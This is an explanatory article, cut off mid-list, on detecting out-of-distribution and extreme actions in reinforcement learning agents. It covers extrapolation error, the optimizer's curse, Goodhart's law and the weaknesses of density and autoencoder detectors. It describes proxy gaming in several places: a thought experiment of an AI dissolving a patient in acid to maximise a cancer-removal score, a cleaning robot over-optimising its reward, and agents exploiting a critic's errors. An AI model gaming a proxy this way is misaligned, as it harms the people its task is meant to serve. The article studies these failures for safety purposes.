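# Detecting out-of-distribution and unreasonable extreme actions in reinforcement learning agents

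## Actions, data and the difference between unusual, extreme and unreasonable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by collecting rewards. Engineers use it to control robots, play games and train language models that use software tools. The agent looks for the action with the highest estimated value, and sometimes settles on one that is absent from the training data and that nobody would want. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is meant to catch such actions by comparing the agent's behaviour with a record of normal behaviour and raising an alarm when the two differ too much. However, an action's unfamiliarity does not determine whether it is harmful, since a new action can be an improvement and a whole profession can make the same mistake for decades.

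### How an agent values an action

At each step, an agent receives a state (a description of the situation), takes an action and gets a numerical reward. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. These probabilities are the environment's dynamics. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose an action in each state. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example in which the agent observes symptoms and test results, and its actions are diagnostic tests and treatments.

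Training aims for a high return, which is the sum of current and future rewards, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Training therefore slightly favors reaching the reward sooner.

The Q-value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Agents commonly learn Q-values with the Bellman update, which uses the fact that a return equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state onward:

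Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over all actions a′ available there. Suppose a surgical agent can order a scan, which gives a reward of −1 and leads to the state "tumour located". In that state the agent currently estimates the value of operating at 8 and of waiting at 3. With γ = 0.9, the new value of the scan is −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. (In practice the algorithm moves the old estimate only part of the way there.) The agent calculates the 6.2 from its own estimate of 8, without having to perform the operation, so any error in that estimate carries over to the value of the scan.

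Whether the agent corrects a wrong estimate of 8 depends on how it gets its data. In online learning, the agent acts, observes the result and learns from it. It operates, scores worse than 8 and lowers the estimate. Levine and colleagues contrast this correction with the offline case, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset of states, actions, rewards and next states and cannot try actions itself. The policy followed by the person or machine that produced the data is called the behaviour policy. In medicine, this is how the physicians in the records usually treated their patients. Offline learning is attractive there because the records already exist and clinicians would not let a half-trained policy treat patients. However, the agent cannot discover its errors on actions the records do not cover, which *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls extrapolation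 error.

### Unusual for this state

An OOD action is one that rarely or never appears in the training data for the current state. Suppose a dataset covers 1,000 cancer patients, of whom 100 had a tumour in a leg bone. Surgeons amputated the leg in 40 of those 100 cases and in none of the other 900. Amputation then makes up 4% of all operations, and a detector that ignored the patient's condition would rate it as familiar for everyone. But the probability of amputation is 40% given a bone tumour in the leg and zero given a lung tumour, so amputating a lung patient's leg is OOD.

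Let β(a|s) be the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in state s, and π(a|s) the same probability for the new policy. For agents with a finite set of actions, Levine and colleagues describe a simple measure, which is the total probability that the new policy gives to actions with β(a|s) ≤ ε, where ε is a small threshold. With ε at 1%, a policy that amputates in 5% of lung cases scores at least 0.05 on those cases. Amputating in half of the leg cases adds nothing to the score, because the surgeons amputated about as often.

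The actions that the behaviour policy takes with more than negligible probability form its support. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, call an action OOD when it falls outside the support. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) more literally calls an action OOD if it is missing from the actions recorded for that state. The definitions can disagree when data is scarce. If surgeons amputate for one lung patient in 2,000, a dataset of 900 records will probably contain no amputations. In practice, no two patients are identical, so a model also has to estimate β from similar cases.

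Whether an action is unusual therefore depends on the policy that collected the data. Levine and colleagues note that if the behaviour policy picks actions uniformly at random, no action is OOD. For example, if a hospital chose treatments by lottery, even lethal treatments would not be unusual in its records.

### Unseen states and changed worlds

A state can also be OOD, if the dataset does not contain it. Mao and colleagues list three ways an agent can end up in one: by taking an OOD action, by chance after ordinary actions, or through an outside disturbance, such as wind or a person getting in the way. They use the term "OOD action" only for actions in states that the dataset contains, because training uses no other states. If no surgeon has treated a certain kind of patient, for example, there is no normal treatment from which an action could deviate.

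Unseen actions corrupt offline training itself, because the Bellman update needs Q-values for the actions that the new policy prefers. Unseen states play no part in offline training and cause problems only once the agent is deployed, where one error tends to lead to another. Levine and colleagues cite a result on imitation learning that shows how these errors can accumulate. Suppose a learner knows the best action for every recorded state and errs at a rate ε on similar states. Over H steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε, because a mistake can lead it to states where the error rate is no longer ε. If the learner can also collect the correct actions for the states it reaches itself, the bound grows as Hε. For ε = 0.001 and H = 100, ignoring constants, the bounds are 10 mistakes and 0.1 mistakes respectively.

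The dynamics can also change, so that a familiar action in a familiar state has a different effect. For example, gravity may be stronger, a motor may have worn down, or a batch of a drug may have half its usual strength.

Much of the published work on "OOD detection in RL" deals with these last two problems and rarely addresses the agent's choice of action. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) notes that the field has no agreed definition, and divides the subject into unfamiliar states and environments with altered dynamics. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) separates sensory anomalies, which distort what the agent observes, such as dust on a robot's camera lens, from semantic anomalies, which alter the dynamics. *OOD-RL-Bench*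 (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, July 2026) has the same emphasis, comparing eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in a simulated moon landing. Some of these anomalies involve actions, but they are faults that the experimenters inject while the agent's policy stays the same.

The choice of reference data matters even more than the choice of fault. Mittag et al. and Prashant et al. both fit their detectors to runs of the trained agent. That is sensible if the agent is sound and the concern is a broken sensor. But if the agent learned to make very bad choices in training, the detector would classify those choices as normal. Detecting bad choices requires reference data from behaviour that people have some reason to trust.

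### Scalpel, laser and acid

A thought experiment from the AI safety literature shows why even a good record is not enough. An AI system is given the task of removing cancer. Its data covers operations in which human surgeons cut out growths with a scalpel, each scored by how few cancerous cells remained. The system now has three options for treating patients itself. It can use a scalpel, as the surgeons did, and do about as well as the best of them. It can use a laser, which is not in the data and removes the growth much more effectively. Or it can dissolve the patient in acid, which is also not in the data and leaves no cancerous cells.

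Acid gets the highest score, even though it would harm the patient. The score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what people care about, which here is the patient's health. Score and health were correlated in the recorded operations, but that correlation does not hold for acid. This kind of failure is called extremal Goodhart.

The definitions above do not distinguish between the two new methods, because the surgeons used neither and β is zero for both. A detector with a finer scale would give them different scores, but acid would not necessarily get the higher one. An acid bath is a liquid on the skin, and by some measures of similarity it may be closer to a routine antiseptic wash than a laser is to anything in the records. Forbidding every unseen action protects the patient from the acid but also rules out the laser.

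Researchers in offline learning face the same trade-off. In *Beyond Penalization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that existing methods suppress useful actions because they penalise all unseen actions alike. They instead sort OOD actions into beneficial and detrimental, using the state that the agent's model predicts and the estimated value of that state. "Beneficial" therefore means beneficial according to the agent's existing reward, which is what is wrong in the cancer example.

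What people mind about acid needs a word of its own. An unreasonable action is one that the people concerned would reject if they understood it, and the definition makes no mention of how often anyone has taken it. Crossing the two properties gives four cases:

| | Reasonable | Unreasonable |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual in the data** | Cutting out the growth with a scalpel | Radical mastectomy for a small, early breast tumour, in records from the decades when it was standard |
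| **Unusual in the data** | Removing the growth with a laser | Dissolving the patient in acid |

The top right cell is the easiest to overlook. A real example is the radical mastectomy, which the American surgeon William Halsted described in 1894. It removes the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes of the armpit. The operation dominated practice for decades, according to the historical review *Breast Cancer Surgery*, and it left women with deformity, damaged shoulders and chronic swelling. *Progress in Local Treatment of Breast Cancer* describes a later randomised trial in which 1,079 women without signs of cancer in the armpit received either the radical operation or a simpler removal of the breast, with or without radiotherapy. After 25 years, overall survival did not differ significantly between the groups. Surgeons and patients had accepted the radical operation because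 they did not know this, which is why the definition includes the words "if they understood it".

The bottom left cell also has a historical example. The Italian surgeon Umberto Veronesi recalls in *The Veronesi quadrantectomy* that his audience took him for a "crazy physician" when he proposed to compare the radical mastectomy, then the standard operation, with one that removed only part of the breast. A trial later found no difference in survival. An OOD detector that used the hospital records of that time as its reference would have wrongly passed the radical mastectomy and wrongly flagged Veronesi's operation. More records of the same kind would not have corrected these errors. The evidence came from surgeons who performed the unusual operation under controlled conditions and followed their patients for years.

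### Where extreme actions fall

An extreme action is one at or near the limit of what the agent can do, or one that pushes the world into an extreme state. Pouring acid, for example, takes little force but can be extreme in the second sense. Extreme actions are often unusual as well, at least when an agent selects them by maximising an estimate. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* learned Q-values from the recorded actions in four datasets from simulated robots, then looked for the action with the highest Q-value in each state. The recorded actions had, on average, between 62% and 84% of the largest possible size, compared with between 95% and 99% for the actions that maximised the Q-value.

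An action at the limit of its range can still be the right one. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) studies why trained agents so often choose the minimum or maximum control setting, which engineers call bang-bang control. One reason applies when the control a lies between −1 and 1 and enters the equations of motion linearly, and the reward depends only on the state. The quantity that the best controller maximises at each moment is then linear in a, so unless its slope is zero, its maximum is at an end of the interval. Adding a cost proportional to a² makes the function curved, and its maximum can then lie between the ends. Agents restricted to the minimum and maximum settings performed about as well as unrestricted ones on most of the paper's simulated tasks. On a real robot, the same behaviour uses energy and wears out the hardware, so the owner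 may well object to actions that earned a high reward in simulation.

Extreme actions can therefore fall in any cell of the table. Full force is usual and reasonable for an agent that has to swing up a pole quickly. Radical mastectomy was an extreme but routine operation. Emergency braking for a child in the road may be missing from a dataset of calm driving, but it is the right action. Acid is extreme, unusual and unreasonable. A detector that flags either extremity or novelty would stop it, but might also flag a laser at full power on both counts.

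A person can immediately tell the laser from the acid without checking how often surgeons have used either. The person knows, among other things, that successful surgery leaves a living patient, and one proposed solution starts from what normally accompanies success in this way. The AI system in the example has a score that ranks acid first and a dataset that contains neither method. Because both methods are unfamiliar to the system, it needs some other information to tell them apart.

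## Why maximising an estimate leads to extreme actions

The system in the cancer example picks acid because it estimates a score for each option and takes the option with the highest score. Many reinforcement learning agents choose actions in roughly this way, and an extreme action can get the highest score for four reasons. The estimates may contain random errors, the data may not cover the action, the reward may track the goal only in ordinary conditions, or the best solution to the task may be extreme. A robot arm at full force looks the same in all four cases, but in the last one full force is the right action.

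### The best of many noisy estimates

Suppose a surgical agent has ten treatments to choose from, all equally good, with a true value of 5. Its estimates are correct on average, but each contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The agent takes the treatment with the highest estimate, which is usually one whose error happened to be large and positive. The highest of ten such errors averages 1.54, according to the exact values in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, so the agent expects about 6.54 and gets 5. With 100 treatments the average is 2.51. For larger numbers of options n, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula:

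expected highest error ≈ (0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

The result is 3.24 for 1,000 options and 4.87 for a million. A robot with six joints and ten settings per joint has a million possible actions. However, similar actions tend to share their errors, which makes the real overestimate smaller.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They show that a decision maker who takes estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect disappointment, even if no single estimate is biased, because the selection introduces bias.

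In the example with ten equal treatments, the agent is overconfident but loses nothing, since any other choice would have been just as good. Nor does the winning treatment have to be OOD. If the options differ in value, the agent will sometimes pick the wrong one, but less often as the differences grow. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the original paper, give figures for three options with errors of standard deviation 1. When the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54 on average. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07. (A faulty simulation had led them to publish 0.22 instead of 0.54.)

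The curse is worse when some estimates are noisier than others, because taking the maximum then favours the options the agent knows least about. Suppose the agent has ten familiar treatments, each with a true value of 5 and an error of standard deviation 0.3, and ten unfamiliar ones, each with a true value of 4 and an error of standard deviation 2. The highest familiar estimate averages 5 + 0.3 × 1.54 = 5.46, and the highest unfamiliar one averages 4 + 2 × 1.54 = 7.08. The agent will choose an unfamiliar treatment about 93% of the time, although every one of them is worse.

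Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian methods before comparing them. Suppose the agent knows that treatments of this kind have true values around 5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. It should then move each estimate towards 5, and move noisier estimates further. The 7.08 shrinks to 5.12 and the 5.46 only to 5.34, so the agent chooses the familiar treatment. However, the agent has to know how large its errors are, and an ordinary Q-network outputs a single number for each action with no indication of how far off it might be.

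### Values for actions that nobody recorded

A Q-network also outputs a number for actions that the dataset does not contain. In the earlier example, a scan was worth 6.2 because it led to a state where the agent valued operating at 8. Now add another action in that state, a radiation dose ten times higher than any in the records. Its true value is −50, but the network, which has never had to predict the result of such a dose, happens to output 20. The update for the scan now uses the 20 in place of the 8:

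−1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17

If a referral with no reward of its own leads to the scan, the referral's value becomes 0.9 × 17 = 15.3. The error has now spread from an action that nobody took to scans and referrals, which are common in the records. If the network had output −80 for the high dose, the maximum would not have selected it, and the scan would have kept its value of 6.2. Errors may occur in both directions, but the update passes on only those that make an action look best. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a double problem in offline learning, because the action with the most optimistic error may also lie outside the data.

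*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* points out that such an optimistic error can even be useful for an online agent, because it leads the agent to collect data where its estimates are least certain. An offline agent collects no new data, so it cannot correct the estimate of 20.

The estimate may even rise during training. A neural network uses the same weights for all actions, so raising the value of the scan can also raise the value of the high dose, which then raises the target for the scan. Suppose each point added to the scan's value adds 1.2 points to the dose's value, and each point added to the dose's value adds 0.9 to the scan's. Each point added to the dose's value then leads to a further 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 points, so the values grow without limit. *SMAC* (2026) describes how an inflated target can also teach the policy to choose bad OOD actions more often,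 and these choices then enter further targets. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that estimates for unfamiliar actions are more uncertain and so tend to contain larger errors, and proposes computing the targets from actions with lower uncertainty.

The most obvious cause of extrapolation error is that actions are missing from the dataset, but Fujimoto, Meger and Precup list two others in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. A dataset may contain an action too few times to show how often each outcome follows. If three patients received a drug and all three recovered, the agent will learn that the drug always works. Training also gives most weight to the most common records, so a network may be accurate on average but wrong about the actions that the new policy prefers. Giving more weight to records of those actions helps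 only if the dataset contains some.

For problems with a finite number of states and actions, the same paper derives how errors combine:

error now = error from wrong outcome frequencies + γ × expected error at the next step

With a discount factor γ close to 1, errors many steps ahead still count almost in full. Kim and Lee (2026) note in *Frictional Q-Learning* that the theoretical upper bound on this error grows with 1/(1 − γ)², even for methods that keep the policy close to the data. That factor is 100 for γ = 0.9 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99. The real error can be far below the bound, but the bound guarantees little about accuracy on long tasks.

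Kim and Lee also argue that the error in an action's estimate depends on the direction in which the action departs from the data, as well as how far it departs. They assume that the recorded actions in each state lie close to a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the full range of actions. A walking robot, for example, moves its hips and knees in coordination. Walking slightly faster than in the data changes all the joints together and stays near the surface, while bending one knee backwards leaves it. In their analysis, the error grows slowest along the surface and fastest at right angles to it, so the estimates for two actions equally far from the data can have very different errors.

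The classic demonstration of extrapolation error is a set of three experiments by Fujimoto, Meger and Precup on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. They used an algorithm called DDPG, which trains two networks. The critic estimates Q-values, and the actor outputs an action for each state. Training adjusts the actor so that its actions get higher values from the critic. In each experiment, one agent collected the data and another learned from it without ever controlling the robot:

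- **Final buffer.** The first agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise in its actions, which gave a large and varied dataset. The second agent then trained on all of it.
- **Concurrent.** Both agents trained at the same time, with the same algorithm and on the same data, but only the first agent acted.
- **Imitation.** A fully trained agent acted as an expert and recorded a million steps, from which the second agent learned.

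The second agent did much worse than the first in all three experiments, and its value estimates were unstable or grew out of control. With the expert data, it soon switched from the expert's actions to others that the critic overrated, and it failed to learn the task. The concurrent experiment is the most informative because the acting agent learned well from the same records, which rules out bad data and a bad algorithm as explanations. Those records included the acting agent's own recent actions, so the results of those actions could correct its overestimates. The gap between the two agents appeared in every trial.

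These results come from an unmodified online algorithm. Later offline methods have built-in protection, starting with the paper's own BCQ algorithm, which limits the agent to actions resembling the data. But protection during training does not necessarily extend to the final choice of action. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to imitate recorded robot actions. They separately trained a critic whose targets used only actions from the dataset, so actions outside it could not inflate the critic's values in the way described above. The policy produces an action by refining random noise in ten steps, and the researchers pushed the action towards higher Q-values during these steps.

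One of the methods Zhou and colleagues compared applies the critic to half-finished, noisy actions, although the critic was trained only on finished ones. It reached higher Q-values than any other method but performed poorly. Its finished actions were also the furthest from the recorded ones, on average over 20 simulated tasks. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the method exploits the critic's errors on OOD actions. Some of the poor performance may instead come from a misleading search direction, since the method missed the best action in a one-dimensional example even with a correct critic. However, that would not explain why the critic gave such poor actions such high Q-values.

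Their own method, which applies the critic only to approximately finished actions, has a milder version of the problem. In most environments, increasing the critic's influence greatly improved performance at first, but too much could reduce it by pushing actions outside the data's support. Critics trained on half or a quarter of the data also gave worse guidance on some tasks.

An action chosen through extrapolation error is out-of-distribution (OOD) by definition. It is often a mistake, but it may turn out to be good, because a high estimate for an unseen action is weak evidence either way. Wang and colleagues sort OOD actions into beneficial and detrimental ones. They checked this sorting on 10,000 states from the data, and the beneficial group had clearly higher Q-values. But those values came from the agent's own critic, so the check shows only that the sorting agrees with the critic,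 and both could overrate the same action.

### A reward that stops tracking its goal

Better value estimates would not have saved the patient from the acid, because the system correctly predicted that acid would leave no cancerous cells. Its reward was only a proxy for the patient's health, and acid earned a high reward while harming the patient. Goodhart's law is the general observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this happens, two of which require only choosing options by their proxy score.

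In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise, so the goal will be lower than the proxy. The optimizer's curse is an example. If goal and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an option that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is expected to be only 2 points above average on the goal. But an option that scores 6 points above average is expected to be 3 points above, so the option with the highest score is still the best choice.

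In extremal Goodhart, an action with a high score can have a worse outcome than one with a moderate score. Suppose a hospital has given a drug in doses of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the benefit to the patient at dose d is 10d − d². The hospital's engineers do not know this formula. They fit a straight line to the five results, get 2 + 6d, and use that as the agent's reward. The line is within 2 points of the true benefit at every recorded dose. The agent can give any dose up to 12.

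| Dose | In the records | Reward | Patient's health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | yes | 14 | 16 |
| 4 | yes | 26 | 24 |
| 5 | no | 32 | 25 |
| 8 | no | 50 | 16 |
| 12 | no | 74 | −24 |

The agent gives the maximum dose, 12, which has the highest estimated reward but leaves the patient much worse off than no treatment. That dose is OOD, but so is dose 5, the best dose of all. A rule that allowed only recorded doses would exclude dose 5 and lose one point.

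Manheim and Garrabrant call this failure model insufficiency. The true relationship is the same at every dose, but the engineers' model of it was too simple. It left out the d² term, which matters little at low doses and a great deal at high ones. More careful analysis of the existing records might have revealed the curve. They contrast this with a change in regime, where the relationship itself changes beyond some point. For example, health might rise in an exactly straight line up to dose 6, above which the liver fails. No analysis of doses from 0 to 4 could reveal that. Their own example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument was built for, so the same reading can correspond to much more damage than before.

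The true reward can also fall without any such change in the relationship. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post introducing a research paper of the same name, describes each policy by its occupancy measure, the distribution of states and actions it visits over time. With finite numbers of states and actions, the possible occupancy measures form a shape with flat sides, and the expected return is a linear function on it. In a simplified example, a cleaning robot can work up to ten hours a day. Its reward is 2 points for each hour in the bedrooms and 1 for each hour in the kitchen, while the true values to its owner are 1 and 2. Training starts from an idle robot and always moves in the direction that raises the reward fastest, which means adding two bedroom hours for every kitchen hour. This also benefits the owner until the day is full, with 6 hours 40 minutes in the bedrooms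 and 3 hours 20 minutes in the kitchen, for a reward of 16.7 and a true value of 13.3. After that, the robot can gain reward only by replacing kitchen hours with bedroom hours. It ends up spending all ten hours in the bedrooms, for a reward of 20 and a true value of 10.

Whether the true value falls at such a limit depends on how far the two rewards differ. If the owner valued a bedroom hour at 3 and a kitchen hour at 2, the swap would have been an improvement. According to the post, the danger grows as training continues, because the policy runs into more limits and may turn the wrong way at each one. The cleaning robot has always cleaned bedrooms, so none of its individual actions is unusual, and a detector that examines one action at a time would miss its extreme schedule.

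In a comment on the post, the researcher John Wentworth objects that this misses the central problem, which he thinks is generalisation, not approximation. If a proxy is within ε of the true value for every available option, choosing the option with the highest proxy loses at most 2ε of true value, because the proxy can overrate the chosen option and underrate the best one by at most ε each. Wentworth thinks the serious failures occur when the proxy is far from the true value outside familiar conditions, as when a bounty on dead snakes leads people to farm snakes. The dosing example fits this description. The reward is within 2 points of the patient's health on the recorded doses, so an agent limited to those doses could lose at most 4 points, but at dose 12 the reward is off by 98. The cleaning robot shows that a fixed disagreement can also do harm, but the 2ε guarantee explains why testing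 a proxy on ordinary behaviour is such weak evidence about an agent that can act outside that range.

### When the limit is the right answer

A driver who wants to cover 200 metres and come to a stop in the shortest possible time should accelerate as hard as the car allows and then brake as hard as it allows. Both the estimates and the reward can be perfect, and the best action will still be at the limit. Whether such bang-bang control is optimal depends partly on what the control costs. In the linear case that Seyde and colleagues analyse, let k be the benefit of one more unit of control at a given moment, counting its effects on later rewards. The best controller then chooses the a between −1 and 1 that maximises k · a minus the cost:

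| Benefit k | No cost | Cost equal to the size of a | Cost equal to a² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A penalty proportional to the force applied, such as a charge for fuel, makes the controller switch between full force and none. Even with a quadratic penalty, full force is best when the benefit is large enough.

Learned policies show the same pattern. Seyde and colleagues found that trained agents kept choosing extreme actions even when they were free to use any setting, particularly in simulated walking, running and finger-spinning tasks. An agent that had to swing up a pole and then balance it used full force for the swing and almost none for balancing. Penalising large actions made behaviour gentler but could hurt performance. In tasks where rewards were rare, agents with a penalty learned to save effort by hardly moving and never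 found the reward, while agents that could only use full force solved the tasks. A four-legged robot trained with penalties moved more smoothly but could score worse on the original task.

Whether such an action is OOD depends on who produced the data. Full braking is routine in a racing driver's records but absent from a careful commuter's. It is correct under the agent's reward in both cases, though passengers may still consider it a mistake if the reward ignored their comfort. The highest-valued actions of the simulated robots described earlier were close to the maximum size. Extrapolation error can push actions to the limit, but so can a correct solution, so the size of those actions does not show which was responsible.

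### Whether trained agents look for a maximum

All of this assumes a search for the highest value, and some AI safety researchers doubt that trained agents perform one. Training selects for behaviour that earned reward, but the resulting network need not search through all possible actions or have reward as a goal. Similarly, a surgeon whose teachers praised careful work does not normally look for ways to get the praise without operating. On this view, the danger lies mainly in designs where one component searches for plans and another grades them, because the first is effectively searching for plans that the second overrates. The optimizer's curse is mild for an agent that compares ten ordinary plans and worst for one that searches through every possible plan.

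One commenter on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* raises a related doubt, arguing that reinforcement learning for language models is probably very unlike the steady climb the post describes, so the post's conclusions may not apply to language models.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, accept that trained models do not maximise their objective, but draw a more pessimistic conclusion. They give three reasons why training falls short: the network cannot represent the perfect solution, the data is finite, and training stops before it finds even the best available network. They argue that each shortfall adds to the difference between what the developers intended and what the model does, on top of any flaw in the objective. Strong optimisation could turn these differences into serious failures, they argue, and nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation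 would do so, so developers should limit how far they optimise. It is hard to dispute that these differences exist, but the case for limiting optimisation depends on the judgement that those in real systems are of the harmful kind, which Maier and colleagues consider plausible but do not measure.

The Hopper experiments are more concrete evidence against the doubters. A DDPG actor is a network that outputs one action without searching, yet it ended up choosing actions that the critic overrated, because many small training adjustments had moved it towards them. So an agent can choose overrated actions even if it does not search when it acts. But DDPG trains the actor against a critic, which is the kind of design the doubters criticise, so the result does not show that every form of training has this effect. The policy that Zhou and colleagues started from had learned only to imitate, and it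 came under pressure to maximise only when they let the critic steer it. How extreme an agent's actions become then depends on how strongly training or later search pushes towards high estimates, and on whether anyone corrects those estimates along the way.

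## Scoring a single action by density, reconstruction error and model disagreement

Developers who cannot rule out bad choices during training can still check each action before the agent carries it out. When the agent proposes an action a in a state s, a detector gives the pair an out-of-distribution (OOD) score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Most scores use one of three measurements: how probable the action is in the training data, how accurately a model trained on that data can reconstruct it, or how much several models' predictions of its result differ. All three try to measure how unfamiliar an action is, not whether people would object to it.

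### Probability and density

The most direct method is to learn the behaviour policy β from the records and raise an alarm when

−ln β(a|s) > τ

where τ is the threshold. If surgeons amputated in 40% of similar cases, amputation scores 0.9. If they did so in 0.1% of cases, it scores 6.9. For a continuous action, such as the position of a cut, the model has to estimate a density (here, probability per millimetre), because any exact position has probability zero.

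A density model with the wrong shape can score an action that experts avoid as more normal than the actions they usually take. Suppose surgeons always avoid a certain artery. Half of them cut about 3 mm to its left and half about 3 mm to its right, with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm on each side. A Gaussian has only one peak. Fitted to these cuts, it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3.04 mm, so its peak is on the artery. Its density is 0.131 there and only 0.081 at the usual positions, so any threshold that flags a cut on the artery also flags the usual cuts. A mixture of two Gaussians has a density of about 0.00000001 on the artery and 0.4 at the usual positions, so a threshold can separate them.

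Gaussians remain popular because they make thresholds easy to set. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses them to score states. It fits one Gaussian for each action the policy chooses, using the internal features that the policy network computes for each state. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest Gaussian, which measures distance in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between features. If the features are Gaussian, the score follows a chi-squared distribution, so a developer can look up the threshold for any false-alarm rate. In one dimension, a 1% rate means flagging anything more than 2.58 standard deviations from the mean. For the single Gaussian in the surgical example, this threshold would accept every cut within 7.8 mm of the artery, including a cut through it.

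Neural networks can learn densities of almost any shape, but they can also assign high likelihoods to unfamiliar data. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, that gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) reproduced this result and also found that a model trained on pictures of clothes gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothes. In both cases, a detector that flags low likelihood would rate the unfamiliar images as more normal than the familiar ones.

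One explanation is that the point of highest density can almost never occur. Suppose a robot plans 20 movements for each of five joints, and the resulting 100 numbers vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest density sets all 100 numbers to exactly 0. Its density is about e⁵⁰ times that of an ordinary plan, yet the robot would practically never produce it, because 100 random numbers are almost never all close to 0 at once. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) mentions a similar account for images, in which the unfamiliar data "sits inside" the training data, with the same mean but less variation. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore tests whether the likelihood is typical of the training data, so an input can be suspicious because its likelihood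 is too high. This test caught the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases, though not in all.

Other researchers have proposed different causes. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, blame the single-peaked Gaussian that many of these networks use internally, the same problem as in the artery example. Replacing it with a mixture lowered the likelihood of the unfamiliar images in both of the pairs above. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, point out that a region can have a very high density and still contain almost no probability if it is thin enough. For example, a density of 100 over a width of 0.00001 gives a probability of only 0.001. To detect such regions, they combine the likelihood with an estimate of how many dimensions the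 data locally occupies.

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) cites work showing that the problem can arise even when the model has learned the true density perfectly. One reason is that density depends on the measurement scale. If doctors give every dose between 1 and 100 mg equally often, all doses have the same density in milligrams. When the same doses are put on a logarithmic scale, 100 mg has 100 times the density of 1 mg, so a density-based detector would give small doses a higher anomaly score.

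Most of this evidence comes from images, which have thousands of dimensions. The problem should be smaller for a single movement of a six-jointed arm, but many current robot policies output a long sequence of movements at once.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder avoids estimating a density. It consists of two networks, an encoder f that compresses an input x into a few numbers and a decoder g that tries to rebuild the input from them. Mittag and colleagues give the usual score:

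score = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

Autoencoders learn only from normal data, so they should reconstruct normal inputs well and others badly. To score an action, developers use a conditional autoencoder, which also receives the state.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that this expectation can fail. Suppose a walking robot always bends its hip and knee by the same angle, between 10 and 30 degrees. An autoencoder can compress each pair of angles into one number, then use that number for both angles when it rebuilds the pair. It would rebuild the extreme action (90, 90) perfectly, although the robot has never bent either joint that far. It would rebuild (20, 40) poorly, because the two angles differ. They prove that linear autoencoders can fail in this way and show that networks with the common ReLU activation can fail in the same way, because they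 become linear beyond the edge of the data. They also found low errors in the empty space between two clusters, which is where the artery lies in the surgical example.

The failure is hard to predict. In Bouman and Heskes's experiments on handwritten digits, whether it occurred depended on which digits counted as normal and on the random starting weights. It sometimes disappeared after one round of training and returned after the next. Developers who have only normal data cannot test for every future anomaly, so a detector of this kind may seem to work well until an anomaly triggers the failure.

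Wang and colleagues, whose sorting of beneficial and detrimental actions came up earlier, use a different kind of reconstruction in their method, DOSER. They train a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove random noise from recorded actions. To score a new action a in state s, they:

1. choose a noise level σ at random and add noise of that size, which gives a noisy action a + σε, where ε is drawn from a standard Gaussian;
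2. ask the network for the original action, given the noisy one, the noise level and the state;
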